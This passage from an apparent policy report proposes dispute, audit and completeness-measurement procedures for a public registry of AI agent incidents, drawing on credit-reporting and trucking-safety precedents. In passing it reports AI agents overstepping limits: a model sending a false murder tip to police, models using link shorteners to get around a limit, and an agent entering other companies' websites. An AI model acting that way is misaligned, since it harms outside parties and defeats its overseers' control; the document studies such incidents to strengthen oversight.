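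Dispute counts have the same weakness. The CFPB estimated that between 1.3% and 3.9% of credit users disputed something in 2011. The range is wide because nobody knew how many people had contacted all three bureaus about the same problem. Checking a random sample of files, as the Federal Trade Commission has done, is a much better way to measure accuracy.

An AI registry should publish how many disputes it receives, who files them and how they end, but it should not present those numbers as its error rate.

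### How trucking companies contest their records

Unlike Smith, an individual disputing a bank's record, AI developers have lawyers, engineers and a commercial interest in every entry, so trucking companies are a closer comparison. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) publishes data each year on about 3 million inspections, 5 million violations and 180,000 vehicles in reportable crashes. Companies, drivers and others can challenge these records through an online system called DataQs.

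FMCSA's *Revisions to DataQs Requirements for MCSAP Grant Funding* (2026) counts 63,548 requests about inspections and violations in 2024, and 8,314 about crashes. That is roughly 1.3 requests for every 100 violations and 4.6 for every 100 vehicles in crashes. In 2011, consumers disputed 1.06% of debts in collection, the type of trade line they disputed most. The comparison is rough, but companies do not seem to contest everything, at least when a typical record is a minor violation, though they contest crashes much more often.

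The state agencies that supply most of the records also decide the challenges. The 2026 rules require three stages of review:

- **Initial review:** the state has 21 days. The officer who issued the violation can't reject the challenge alone.
- **Reconsideration:** someone else in the same agency has another 21 days. That person can't be the officer or the officer's immediate supervisor.
- **Final review:** a senior official or another independent decision-maker has 45 days. Nobody from the earlier stages can take part.

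The company has 30 days to appeal after each of the first two decisions. A case that uses all the time allowed can take 147 days, plus any pauses while the state waits for more evidence. When a state refuses a correction on the merits, it must name the decision-maker, list the evidence and give specific reasons.

Under the rules, the reviewers are independent of each other but all work for the state. The Truckload Carriers Association warned that bias could persist if every reviewer came from the same agency. FMCSA (2023) had proposed hearing appeals itself, but under the new rules the state makes the final decision. Brown (2026), in *The Need for an Independent Final Appeal in DataQs Reform*, questions whether the state's decision is independent enough for significant disputes.

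All 50 states had adopted the new procedures by October 2026 (Garner-Bunch 2026, *FMCSA*), so it is too early to judge the results. States that already had similar reviews told the agency they receive fewer repeat requests. That is encouraging, but companies may be asking less often because they have given up rather than because they accept the decisions.

### The product safety database and Company Doe

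SaferProducts.gov, the US government's public database of reports about dangerous products, handles disputes differently. Consumers, doctors, local officials and others submit reports to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, the commission should send a report to the manufacturer within five business days where practicable, and normally publishes it ten business days later. The manufacturer can add a comment or claim that the report is materially inaccurate.

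The commission, which is neither the product's maker nor usually the source of the report, decides such claims. A 2011 amendment lets it delay publication by five more days while it considers a claim. If it still hasn't decided by then, it publishes the report and can correct or remove it later, so a manufacturer can't keep a report out of the database just by disputing it.

A manufacturer can still go to court. In 2011 a company sued to block a report that linked an infant's death to its product. A federal judge ruled in 2012 that the report was materially inaccurate and barred the commission from publishing it. The judge also let the company sue as "Company Doe" and sealed the case, so the public could not learn who had sued or assess the evidence. Three consumer groups appealed against the secrecy. In *Company Doe v. Public Citizen* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the sealing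 violated the public's right of access and that the company could not remain anonymous. The appeal did not cover the ban on publishing the report, so the ban stayed in force.

The company may well have been right about the report. A registry that can't remove a false accusation would be unfair, and developers would have good reason to fight it. But because the case was secret, nobody outside it could check whether the judge had corrected an error or suppressed a warning. An AI registry should be able to keep some evidence confidential while disclosing that a dispute exists, who filed it and what it is about.

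| | Credit bureau | DataQs | SaferProducts.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Usually the furnisher, in practice | The state agency, in three stages | The federal commission |
| Time limit | Generally 30 days | 21, 21 and 45 days | Up to 15 business days before publication |
| If time runs out | The bureau deletes an unverified item | The challenge stays open | The commission publishes the report |
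| Explanation | Result letter to the consumer | Written reasons to the requester | The manufacturer's comment appears with the report |

### A procedure for AI records

Credit law gives the right to dispute a record mainly to the consumer it describes. An AI registry should accept disputes from victims, auditors and researchers as well as developers, because a developer has no reason to challenge a record that makes it look better than it should. A victim might say that a developer had understated the harm, and an auditor might say that the registry had shortened a finding until it was misleading. Competitors could also file, under their own names. Everyone who files would have to identify the disputed field, supply evidence and declare any financial interest.

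The procedure could have four steps:

1. The disputant files the claim, and the registry sends it to everyone who supplied information for the entry. They have 14 days to respond.
2. A staff member who had no part in entering or matching the record decides within 21 days of the filing.
3. Either side has 30 days to appeal by identifying a specific error in that decision.
4. A panel of three outsiders decides the appeal within 45 days. Nobody on the panel may have recent financial ties to the developer, its competitors or the party that supplied the record.

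Disputing a record would take at most 96 days, compared with 147 for DataQs. The registry should be able to investigate disputes properly because it would have so few records. If all 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' catalog were disputed and each investigation took 20 hours, the total would be 9,740 hours, or a year's work for five or six people.

**Confidential evidence.** A developer may need to produce logs that contain customers' data or details of a security flaw, and a hospital may need to produce patient records. The panel and one named representative of each side should be able to read this evidence under a confidentiality agreement. If some of it is too sensitive even for the other side's representative, the panel should give that side a summary and a chance to respond. Otherwise a researcher could lose a dispute because of a log that only the developer and the panel had seen.

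While a dispute is open, the registry should keep the entry visible and mark only the contested field as "disputed", with a link to the claim. If it marked the whole entry, a developer could challenge one date and make readers doubt that the incident had happened.

Whichever side wins a dispute, the registry should publish the same details that DataQs now requires for a refusal, because a victim who loses needs to know why as much as a developer does.

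The registry should keep a permanent history of corrections, recording the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason for each. When it removes an entry, it should keep the entry's number and a short explanation, such as "withdrawn: another company's model was responsible", without repeating the accusation. Staff could then compare new reports, including those from other furnishers, with withdrawn entries, a check that the CFPB accuses Experian of lacking.

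Corrections also have to reach people who have already copied the record. The CFPB (2023) frequently sees consumers try to correct an error and get a different outcome at each bureau. A single registry avoids part of this problem, but it should still send every correction to the insurers, buyers and other databases that subscribe to its records.

### Why silence should not delete a record

The rule that a bureau must delete an unverified item works fairly well for Smith. She wants the late payment removed, the bank has the records, and the bank loses very little if it fails to answer. Because of the deadline, the bank can't keep an error in her file by ignoring her.

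But an AI developer would often be both the subject of the record and its furnisher. If the registry copied the rule, the developer could report an incident as the law requires, dispute its own report a month later and decline to verify it. The registry would then have to delete the report after 30 days.

The rule would also cause problems in honest disputes. Suppose a developer reports that its agent exposed 50 patients' records, and the hospital disputes the entry because the true number was 5,000. If the developer doesn't answer, the registry would have to delete the whole entry, even though the hospital only wanted the number corrected.

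Outside furnishers can also stop responding. A victim may move, fear a lawsuit or accept a settlement that forbids discussing the case. If the registry deleted reports whenever the furnisher didn't respond to a dispute, a developer could pay the victim to stop talking and then dispute the report.

Greyhound, the bus company, suggested a similar rule to FMCSA. A request would be granted if the state was responsible for a long delay and denied if the requester was. FMCSA refused because "[d]ecisions must be based on the validity of the claim."

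The AI registry should follow FMCSA. If a party fails to answer, staff should decide on the evidence they have. If the silent party is a developer that controls the relevant logs, staff should assume the logs would not have helped it, unless it has a good reason for withholding them. In the hospital's case, the entry would change to "5,000, according to the hospital; the developer did not respond".

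This rule needs a limit to protect developers from baseless reports. If an outside furnisher disappears and no other evidence supports its report, the registry should move the report out of the developer's main file and mark it "unverified". Anyone with new evidence could ask to restore it.

### Developers that contest everything

A large AI developer could afford to challenge every unfavourable entry, and this could bias the registry even if the people deciding the disputes were fair. Suppose a developer has 100 entries: 80 are accurate, 10 are too harsh and 10 are too lenient. The developer claims that all 100 are too harsh. The people deciding the disputes are right 90% of the time, whichever side is correct.

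They soften nine of the ten entries that are too harsh. But they also wrongly soften nine of the other 90, about eight of which had been accurate.

| | Too harsh | Accurate | Too lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any disputes | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Developer disputes all 100 | 1 | 81 | 18 |
| Developer disputes 20, including the 10 harsh ones | 1 | 88 | 11 |

If the developer disputes everything, the number of wrong entries falls only from 20 to 19, and almost all of the remaining errors now favour the developer. If it disputes only the entries it has some reason to doubt, the number falls to 12. The registry should therefore encourage selective disputes.

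DataQs puts the burden of proof on the person who files the request, and lets states reject appeals that express disagreement without identifying an error. An AI registry could adopt both rules for developers. Overdrive's *FMCSA's state DataQs reform sparks call for 'frivolous'-challenge penalties* (2026) covers a proposal to penalize frivolous challenges as well. A fine large enough to deter a leading AI developer would ruin a start-up, and even a small one might deter a victim from disputing a record. It would be better to publish how many of its entries each developer disputes and how often it wins. An insurer would give little credence to a developer that disputed 95% of its entries and won 5% of those disputes.

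Staff should also review a random sample of undisputed entries for errors that make them too harsh or too lenient. The ten lenient entries in the example stay uncorrected because the only party filing disputes benefits from them. If victims and researchers disputed those ten as well, the same decision-makers would correct about nine.

### Missing records

Nobody is likely to dispute the omission of a record that would make its subject look bad. ProPublica interviewed Kwami Abdul-Bey, who complained because the credit bureaus had erroneously deleted ten years of his mortgage history, leaving him unable to refinance his home. He would have had no reason to complain if they had deleted ten years of missed payments.

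The registry could also accept claims of omission from anyone with evidence of an unreported incident. The developer would have to file a report, explain why the event did not qualify, or sign a statement that it had searched specified logs and found nothing. The registry should list these claims separately until staff have checked them, so that rumours don't enter the developer's file.

This would help when a victim, an employee or a journalist knows about the event. The companies whose websites Gemini entered in May 2026, for example, could have filed a claim if they had noticed the intrusion and traced it. This would not help with incidents that no outsider knows about, so the registry would still need auditors to search developers' logs.

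### One contested entry, from claim to decision

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and the sample entry for that incident shows how disputing a record could work. The facts of the incident are real, but the disputes below are invented.

Suppose Anthropic disputes two parts of the entry. It says the entry should not call the event "probably a control incident", because the model's instructions told it to invent and carry out tasks and did not prohibit forms. It also objects that the severity field quotes the police calling the delay "unacceptable", which describes how late the warning came, not how serious the tip was. Separately, a researcher points out that the detection date, September 28, comes from a press report, and asks for evidence that nobody at Anthropic had noticed the tip earlier.

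The registry marks the three fields as "disputed" and leaves the rest of the entry unchanged. It asks Anthropic for the full instructions, the transcript and the review log, and asks the police for the text of the tip. Suppose Anthropic sends the instructions and transcript in confidence but never answers the request for the log.

The staff member can settle the severity claim immediately. Anthropic is right, so the staff member moves the quotation to the field for when the police were told and replaces it with the police's other comment, that it was serious for an AI to pose as someone who knew about a killing. The correction keeps both sides' views of the severity in the record.

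The classification is harder to decide, because Anthropic can reasonably argue that a model told to invent tasks was following its instructions when it invented one. But the instructions also banned things like logins and purchases, which suggests that Anthropic did not want the model to affect other people's systems. That amounts to an implicit policy, which the federal definition covers. The staff member keeps the classification, and Anthropic appeals.

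The panel would probably reach the same decision unless the confidential material showed that someone at Anthropic had approved sending real forms to outside organisations. The word "probably" should also stay.

| Disputed field | Decision | Entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Anthropic's claim upheld | "Minimal real-world impact" (Anthropic); serious for an AI to pose as someone with knowledge of a killing (police) |
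| Classification | Anthropic's claim rejected on appeal | Probably a control incident, under an implicit policy; Anthropic disagrees, with a link to its argument |
| Date of detection | Researcher's claim partly upheld | September 28, 2026, according to a press report; Anthropic did not supply its review log |

The credit bureaus' rule would have required the registry to delete the detection date when Anthropic failed to verify it. Readers would have lost the only evidence that the tip went unnoticed for 72 days. Under the rule proposed here, the registry keeps the date and adds a note identifying the log that the next auditor should ask for.

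## Measuring how accurate the registry is

Because disputes miss the errors that nobody contests, estimating how many errors there are altogether means choosing records at random and checking them.

The *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, describes the most thorough check of this kind on US credit reports. Congress ordered the check in 2003, and the FTC ran two pilot studies first. In the second, only 7 of 128 participants (5.5%) had confirmed errors that could affect a credit score, according to the FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2008). But both pilots attracted too many people with high scores, who tend to have fewer errors.

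### How 1,001 people checked their credit reports

For the main study, the FTC drew a random sample of 200,100 people from the three national bureaus' databases, trimmed it to match the bureaus' relative sizes, and sorted the remaining people into 25 bands by credit score. It set a target number of participants for each band so that their scores would be distributed like the country's. People with low scores were less likely to accept, so the FTC sent them more invitations and offered them $75 instead of $25.

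The researchers mailed 28,549 invitations, and 3,045 came back undelivered. Of the remaining invitees, 3.9% completed the study. The researchers excluded two people whose information seemed unreliable, which left 1,001 participants with 2,968 credit reports.

If Elizabeth Smith had taken part, the study would have gone like this:

1. A research associate from one of two universities draws her three reports and scores, saves a frozen copy, and mails her the reports with a guide to reading them.
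2. They go through each report together by phone. The associate can clear up some confusion, for instance when Smith doesn't recognise the name of a company that handles one of her own accounts.
3. If she finds an error that could affect her score, such as a debt that isn't hers, the associate writes a dispute letter to the bureau, and Smith signs and posts it. A misspelt address doesn't count.
4. FICO recalculates her score from the frozen copy, assuming that everything she has claimed is right.
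5. At least eight weeks later, the associate draws her reports again to see what the bureau changed. If it made only some of the changes, FICO recalculates the score with those alone.

The frozen copy was important because credit scores also change as balances change and old debts drop off. FICO could isolate the effect of the corrections by applying them to that copy.

### Why one study produced several error rates

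News stories about the study have given error rates of 26%, about 20% and 5%. All three are correct, but they measure different things.

| What the FTC counted | People | Share of the 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect a score, and disputed it | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed as a result | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change | 129 | 13% |
| Had every disputed item changed | 97 | 9.7% |
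| Moved into a better risk tier for a car loan | 52 | 5.2% |

The 26% figure is based on the participants' own claims. The 21% figure counts only cases where a bureau changed something, which the FTC treated as confirming an error. Many of these changes had little or no effect on a score. For more than half of the 129 people whose scores changed, the largest change was under 20 points.

The 5% figure counts people whose scores rose enough to cross a cutoff that lenders use to set interest rates. The FTC counted these crossings as well as point changes because a one-point rise can cross a cutoff while a 25-point rise can fall short of one. FTC official Maneesha Mithal told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that errors of this size probably made credit more expensive for one participant in 20.

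Counting reports instead of people lowers the figure further, since only 65 of the 2,968 reports (2.2%) had an error that put the person in a worse tier. A consumer group and a credit bureau could therefore both truthfully cite these results, the first to say that one American in five has an error on a credit report, and the second to say that about 98% of reports have no error that would raise the cost of a car loan.

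Analysts can also get slightly different results from the same participants. In *Credit usage, payment behavior, and the accuracy of consumer credit files*, Smith, Staten and colleagues (2018) reported that 5.5% crossed a tier, compared with the FTC's 5.2%. Several of them had run the interviews for the FTC, which attributes minor discrepancies between its figures and its contractor's to small differences in definitions.

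A "confirmed" error may not be a real one, because a bureau deletes an account when the lender can't verify it, even if the account was right. Some real errors may also have gone unconfirmed, since 56 people filed disputes and got no changes.

In a 2015 follow-up study, the FTC went back to people with unresolved disputes. Of the 121 who took part, 37 accepted that the disputed information was right, and 84 still thought that at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 planned to drop the dispute. Nearly a third of the group had changed their minds, which is a good reason not to treat the 26% figure as a count of real errors.

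The follow-up also found two cases in which deleted information had returned to people's reports, about 1% of the people whose reports had changed. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as 3% or 4%. The CFPB later accused Experian of allowing this kind of error.

### The credit industry's much lower figure

In 2011 the Policy & Economic Research Council (PERC) published a similar study that the bureaus' trade association had paid for. It found that about 0.5% of reports had an error that put the person in a worse credit tier, a tenth of the FTC's 5.2%. *Comparing FTC and PERC Studies* (Turner, Varghese and colleagues, 2013) shows where most of the difference comes from. PERC staff wrote it, but the arithmetic is easy to follow.

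| What the figure counts | Share with a tier-changing error |
|---|---|
| FTC: people, across up to three reports each | 5.2% |
| FTC: individual reports | 2.2% |
| PERC: individual reports, if everyone who found an error had disputed it | About 1.2% |
| PERC: individual reports, as published | About 0.5% |

Each step roughly halves the figure. The first step does so because a person with three reports has three chances of an error. Most of PERC's 2,338 participants looked at only one report.

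The second step, from 2.2% to 1.2%, is probably due to differences in how the participants searched for errors. The FTC gave each of them an expert to talk to, while PERC gave them a guidebook and a list of common questions. The studies also used different credit scores and tiers.

The last step, to 1.2%, adjusts for disputes that people never filed. PERC's participants found possible errors in about 19% of reports but disputed only about 13%. The adjustment assumes that people who didn't file a dispute would have gained as much from one as those who did. That probably makes 1.2% too high, since people are more likely to dispute an error that is costing them money.

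In a reply to its critics, PERC accepted that a coach might find more errors, but argued that coaching could put off people who were embarrassed about their debts or short of time. The FTC's response rate was almost the same as PERC's (3.9% against 4.1%), so any such effect seems to have been small, although the FTC's payments may have raised its rate.

An operator of an AI registry could choose among similar figures and publish the most flattering one. It should therefore define a material error before the check begins, and report both how many records had any error and how many had a material one. A material error would be one that could change a user's decision, such as naming the wrong developer, giving the wrong severity or omitting a victim. A misspelt product name would usually not count.

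### Counting errors per record

A long file is more likely to contain an error than a short one, even if the records in both are equally reliable. In an example from Turner and colleagues, a person has data from ten sources, each wrong 1% of the time, so the chance of at least one error is close to 10%. Smith and colleagues make the same point about credit accounts and add that accounts with late payments or debt collectors involved carry the highest risk of error.

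This makes it hard to compare a person's credit file with a developer's, so a rate per record would be more useful. The FTC did not highlight one, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The bureaus changed 395 disputed trade line entries and 267 collection entries in the 2,968 reports. If each report covered 13 debts, the CFPB's average for 2012, there were about 38,600 entries, and about 1.7% of them had a confirmed error.

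At that rate, a long file would probably contain at least one error. If a developer has 100 records and each has a 1.7% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the file is 1 − 0.983¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. A registry could therefore match the credit bureaus' error rate per record and still have a mistake in most large developers' files.

### What volunteers can show

No one appears to have repeated the FTC's full study since. The newer figures vary widely and come mostly from surveys by Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers.

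Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup Improving the Accuracy of Credit Reports* (2024) found that 44% of volunteers who checked their reports saw at least one error, and 27% saw one involving a debt. But in the organisation's October 2023 survey of a representative sample of 2,087 adults, only 11% of those who had ever checked a report said they had spotted an error.

The 44% figure is probably too high for the whole country, because the survey invited people to look for mistakes and almost 35% of those who answered had household incomes below $20,000. The 11% figure is probably too low, because it depends on people remembering errors they noticed without any guidance, perhaps years earlier. Neither survey used disputes to confirm the errors.

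Surveys of volunteers are also a poor guide to trends. Syed Ejaz (2021), then at Consumer Reports, told Congress that 11% of the volunteers in an earlier round had found a mistake in their account information. The share was more than twice as high in 2024, but that doesn't show that such errors became more common, because the later survey asked about debts differently and recruited many people through a different nonprofit.

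A self-selected survey can still show that a problem exists and what it looks like. One respondent in 2024 couldn't get her Experian report because the questions meant to verify her identity were about her ex-husband and his wife. This suggests that somebody's records were in the wrong file. A survey can also miss the worst cases, because people who can't get their reports can't check them for errors, and almost a quarter of respondents couldn't get theirs.

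The FTC's study was much better, but its participants were volunteers too. The FTC used anonymous credit data to compare them with people who had ignored the invitation. The two groups were similar in most respects, including late payments and debts in collection, but the participants had more than twice as many accounts already under dispute. People who suspect an error may be keener to join such a study, which would raise the measured error rate, while people who have already had errors fixed would lower it. The FTC expected any overall bias to be modest.

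A more serious limit for anyone hoping to copy the study's method is that, like the dispute system, it relied on people reading their own files, and people find false entries much more readily than missing ones. Vander Nat and Rothstein (2010) explain in *Report to Congress Under Section 319* that the study would not cover errors in the consumer's favour, because they knew of no way to find them by asking consumers to review reports. It would not cover omissions either, because they had no affordable way to detect them reliably.

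An AI developer checking its own file would have the same blind spot, with far more money at stake. If a registry copied the FTC's study exactly, it would find most of the entries that are too harsh, few that are too lenient, and almost none of the missing incidents. It could report a very low error rate even if half of the incidents were missing.

Developers might not take part. The AI Incident Database has tried to collect official responses from the companies involved in its incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of the incidents added since that effort began include a response.

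### Checking records against logs

AI agents usually leave detailed logs, which give a registry a source of evidence that the FTC lacked. An outside auditor could check the registry's entries against the logs, and search the logs for incidents missing from the registry.

The auditor picks records from the registry at random, saves a copy of each, and compares every field with the developer's logs and the victim's own records. For the record of the false murder tip, for example, the auditor could use the logs to verify the model version and the exact instructions, and the police system to verify the time. The auditor marks each field as right, wrong or impossible to verify. The auditor should also note whether each error makes the developer look better or worse, because ten errors that all favor the developer are worse than ten that cancel out.

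The auditor starts from the logs, picks agent runs, and checks whether any reportable events in them reached the registry. This finds missing records, but random selection alone would be far too slow. Anthropic's earlier review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including one.

The auditor should instead have software rank the runs by how suspicious they look, then read all the top-ranked ones. Reading a random sample of the rest would give some idea of what the software misses.

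Both checks depend on the developer keeping its logs and not choosing which ones the auditor sees. If the logs for a sampled record no longer exist, the auditor should report the record as unverifiable and not replace it with one that is easier to verify. Otherwise a developer could improve its results by deleting the logs of its worst incidents.

### Two coders working blind

Logs can show when something happened, but not always whether it was serious or whether it was an incident at all. For these fields, the registry's operators need to check whether two trained people would reach the same answer. Richards and colleagues had two authors label the groups harmed in 962 incidents and cross-check the labels. Cross-checking is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but measuring agreement requires each person to finish before seeing the other's answers. The Agent Incident Registry has no measure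 of agreement.

Suppose two coders separately classify 200 records as incidents or near misses.

| | Coder B: incident | Coder B: near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: incident | 168 | 12 |
| Coder A: near miss | 12 | 8 |

The two coders agree on 176 records, or 88%, but they would often agree even if they were guessing, because each calls 90% of the records incidents. The chance that both say "incident" is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that both say "near miss" is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so guessing alone would produce 82% agreement.

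Cohen's kappa, a standard agreement score, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often look for at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels, so 0.33 is poor. The score is low because at least one coder saw a near miss in 32 of the records in the table, but the coders agreed on only eight. The written definition of a near miss would probably be the problem, and the operator should fix it before retraining or replacing the coders.

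Kappa can be low just because one category is rare, so the registry should publish the whole table as well as the score. It should also calculate kappa separately for each field that needs judgement. For severity, it could use a weighted version, which penalises a disagreement between "minor" and "critical" more than one between "minor" and "moderate". A high kappa wouldn't prove that the coders were right, since they could both be applying the same bad rule consistently.

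### Planted reports

Turner and colleagues suggest adding false information to credit reports, including errors in the consumer's favour, to see how well consumers spot it. An AI registry could test its staff this way. An auditor would file reports with known faults, such as an incident already in the registry under a product's old name, or a withdrawn accusation resubmitted by a new furnisher. The auditor would keep a sealed list of the fake reports and remove them before publication, so that no real company appeared to have caused an invented incident.

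Auditors could also plant events inside a developer. With management's consent but without warning the monitoring team, an auditor could have an AI agent submit an unauthorised form to a website that the auditor owns, then check whether the developer reports it. This would test every step from detection to filing. If the auditor planted 50 such events and the developer reported 35, its reporting rate for events of that kind would be about 70%, with a plausible range of 56% to 81%.

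Government investigators already do something similar with data companies. Mithal reported that FTC staff posed as customers of dozens of information brokers to see whether the brokers would sell personal data for uses such as hiring and lending. Ten seemed willing to sell it without following credit reporting law, and the FTC sent them warning letters. A developer might behave unusually well if it knew it was being audited, so the planted events should be spread over the year.

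### Checking corrections again

A correction can fail later, as the FTC's follow-up showed. The registry should check corrected records again after about two months and after a year. The auditor should confirm that the right field changed, that the old error hasn't returned and that the edit didn't introduce a new one. The auditor should also ask a few subscribers for their copies to check that the correction reached them.

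### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Searching logs is expensive, and some developers will refuse to allow it. The registry can estimate its completeness more cheaply by comparing two lists of incidents. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

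Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The registry then contains 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 incidents. The outsiders found 12 of the developers' 40, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all incidents, the total is about 30 / 0.3 = 100.

This simple calculation tends to overshoot when the numbers are small. The Chapman estimate corrects for that:

(40 + 1) × (30 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 97

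The 58 known incidents are therefore about 60% of the total, and the developers' own reports cover about 41%. Because the overlap is only 12 incidents, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 65 to 129, so the registry should report completeness as "about 60%, and probably between 45% and 90%".

Even that range rests on the doubtful assumption that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other list. Famous incidents violate this assumption, because once a break-in is in the newspapers, outsiders will record it and the developer has little choice but to report it. That increases the overlap and makes it look as though both sides are finding most incidents.

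Suppose 10 of the 12 shared incidents were famous and certain to reach both lists. Of the rest, developers reported 30, outsiders found 20, and only 2 appear on both lists. The Chapman estimate for these is 31 × 21 / 3 − 1 = 216, so the total is 226 and the registry holds only about 26% of it, not 60%. This estimate is very uncertain because it depends on two shared incidents, but it shows that the first calculation could greatly overstate the registry's coverage.

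Outsiders who find incidents by reading the developers' own announcements create the same problem. The registry should count an outsider's discovery only if it came from independent evidence.

Other errors make the registry look less complete than it is. If developers mostly report failures in internal tests while outsiders mostly find failures in public products, the two lists will overlap too little. Overlap will also be undercounted if staff don't recognise that two reports describe the same incident. If they failed to match three of the 12 shared incidents, the estimated total would rise from 97 to 126, and completeness would appear to fall from 60% to 48%.

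For serious incidents, fame probably matters more than these effects, so it is safer to treat the 60% as an upper limit. The method also can't count incidents that had no chance of reaching one of the lists. For instance, outsiders had no way to notice when Claude models used link shorteners to get around a limit. A third list, drawn from the auditors' log searches, would help in such cases. The registry should also make separate estimates for famous and obscure incidents wherever it has enough of each.

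### How many records to check

Suppose an auditor checks 60 randomly chosen records against the logs and finds no errors. The registry's error rate is then probably below 5%, but the registry may still contain errors. If 5% of all its records were wrong, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

If an auditor finds no errors, dividing three by the number of records checked gives roughly the highest error rate that is plausible at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs to check about 300 records and find no errors. If three of the 300 were wrong, the observed rate would be 1%, but the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%.

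A small registry needs fewer checks because each one covers a larger share of the records. In a registry of 487 records, the size of Kumar and colleagues' catalog, checking about 220 and finding no errors would make it unlikely that five or more of the 487 were wrong. With that many checks, the operator might as well check all 487. The operator might as well check all of a single developer's file too, since it will rarely contain 300 incidents.

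These figures assume that the auditor catches every error. If a test with planted errors shows that the auditor catches only 80%, then 60 clean records mean the error rate is probably below about 6%, not 5%. Checking 15 fields in each of 60 records amounts to fewer than 900 independent checks, because a careless report often has errors in several fields.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

An engineer looking for lessons can tolerate more errors than a regulator deciding whether a company may operate. The error limits in the table below are judgements, not research findings. They depend mainly on how much harm a wrong record would do and whether the user has other evidence. They apply to material errors and serious incidents.

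By these limits, a registry with the credit bureaus' error rate of roughly 1.7% would be accurate enough for purchasing and just accurate enough for insurance, but not for licensing. But the bureaus' rate leaves out errors in the consumer's favour, so their true rate is probably higher. Completeness would be a bigger obstacle. A registry that included 60% of serious incidents, as in the first estimate above, would be complete enough only for learning from failures.

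| Use | Most records that may be wrong | Clean random checks needed | Fewest serious incidents it may hold | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from failures | 10% | About 30 | No minimum | One well-described failure can be useful, and engineers can check the details before changing a system |
| Purchasing | 5% | About 60 | 70%, and similar for each developer | A hospital can run its own trial and cancel a contract, but uneven reporting would favour the developer that hides the most |
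| Insurance | 2% | About 150 | 80%, with a stated range | An insurer can charge extra for random errors across many policies, but not for a bias it doesn't know about |
| Licensing | 1%, with every decisive record checked individually | About 300 | 95% | A wrong refusal could close a company and a wrong approval could endanger the public; a regulator can also be given the power to demand logs |

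## Comparing developers by their records

A registry could meet every limit in that table, or even have every record correct, and still mislead a hospital that used it to choose between two developers. The number of incidents in a developer's file depends on how safe its models are, but also on how much people use them, how hard the developer looks for failures and how readily it reports what it finds.

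Lenders can check credit scores against whether borrowers later repay. A scoring company can score millions of borrowers, wait two years and count how many in each score band fell 90 days behind on payments. If people with high scores defaulted as often as people with low ones, lenders would soon notice.

A developer score would cover a few dozen developers and very few severe incidents. Suppose someone scores 30 developers, and three of them have a severe incident in the next two years. Even if the scores were random, all three would be in the riskier half about 11% of the time, so a score that placed them there could still have no predictive value.

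### What a raw count measures

Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 184 (38%) of the 487 records in their Agent Incident Registry. That share mostly reflects how the events became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 | 95% |
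| Flaw that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

If there had been twice as many disclosures and demonstrations, and harm had been just as rare among them, the overall share would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer.

The main group in the catalog is the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. None of the 75 records from the largest source did, so leaving that source out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises the share to 40%.

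The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. In the main group, 8% of the records about assistants involved realized harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Most of the records about assistants come from researchers and bug hunters, while more than half of those about fully autonomous agents describe real attacks and failures, so the gap doesn't show that autonomy makes agents several times as dangerous. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalog so that each type had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares ranged only from 34% to 45%. Some of the adjusted figures depend on one or two records, so they don't show that autonomy is harmless either.

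A developer that invites people to report flaws will have more records in such a catalog than one that ignores them. Kumar and colleagues note that vendors with mature disclosure programs become more visible, and that people seldom report controls that worked. They say the catalog does not support vendor rankings.

Collecting more reports doesn't make developers' records comparable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* counts 3,607 incidents that users described in public posts, 121 of which a language model rated severe. The collection is useful for finding examples, but the reports are unverified and nobody knows how many sessions went well. A coding tool popular with people who post on GitHub would look worse than an equally safe tool whose users rarely post.

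### Four incidents against nine

A fairer comparison divides incidents by exposure, measured here in agent-hours. The figures for these two developers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the registry | 4 | 9 |
| Agent-hours | 100 million | 300 million |
| Incidents per 100 million agent-hours | 4 | 3 |
| 95% interval for that rate | About 1.1 to 10.2 | About 1.4 to 5.7 |
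| Share of incidents that come to light | 80% | 30% |
| True incidents per 100 million agent-hours | 5 | 10 |

B has more recorded incidents, but A has a higher recorded rate. The intervals for the two rates overlap so much that these data don't distinguish the developers. If incidents were recorded at the same underlying rate for both, A would have at least four of the 13 incidents about 42% of the time. The registry would need roughly 17 times as much data, with about 67 incidents for A and 151 for B, before a gap of this size would be hard to attribute to chance.

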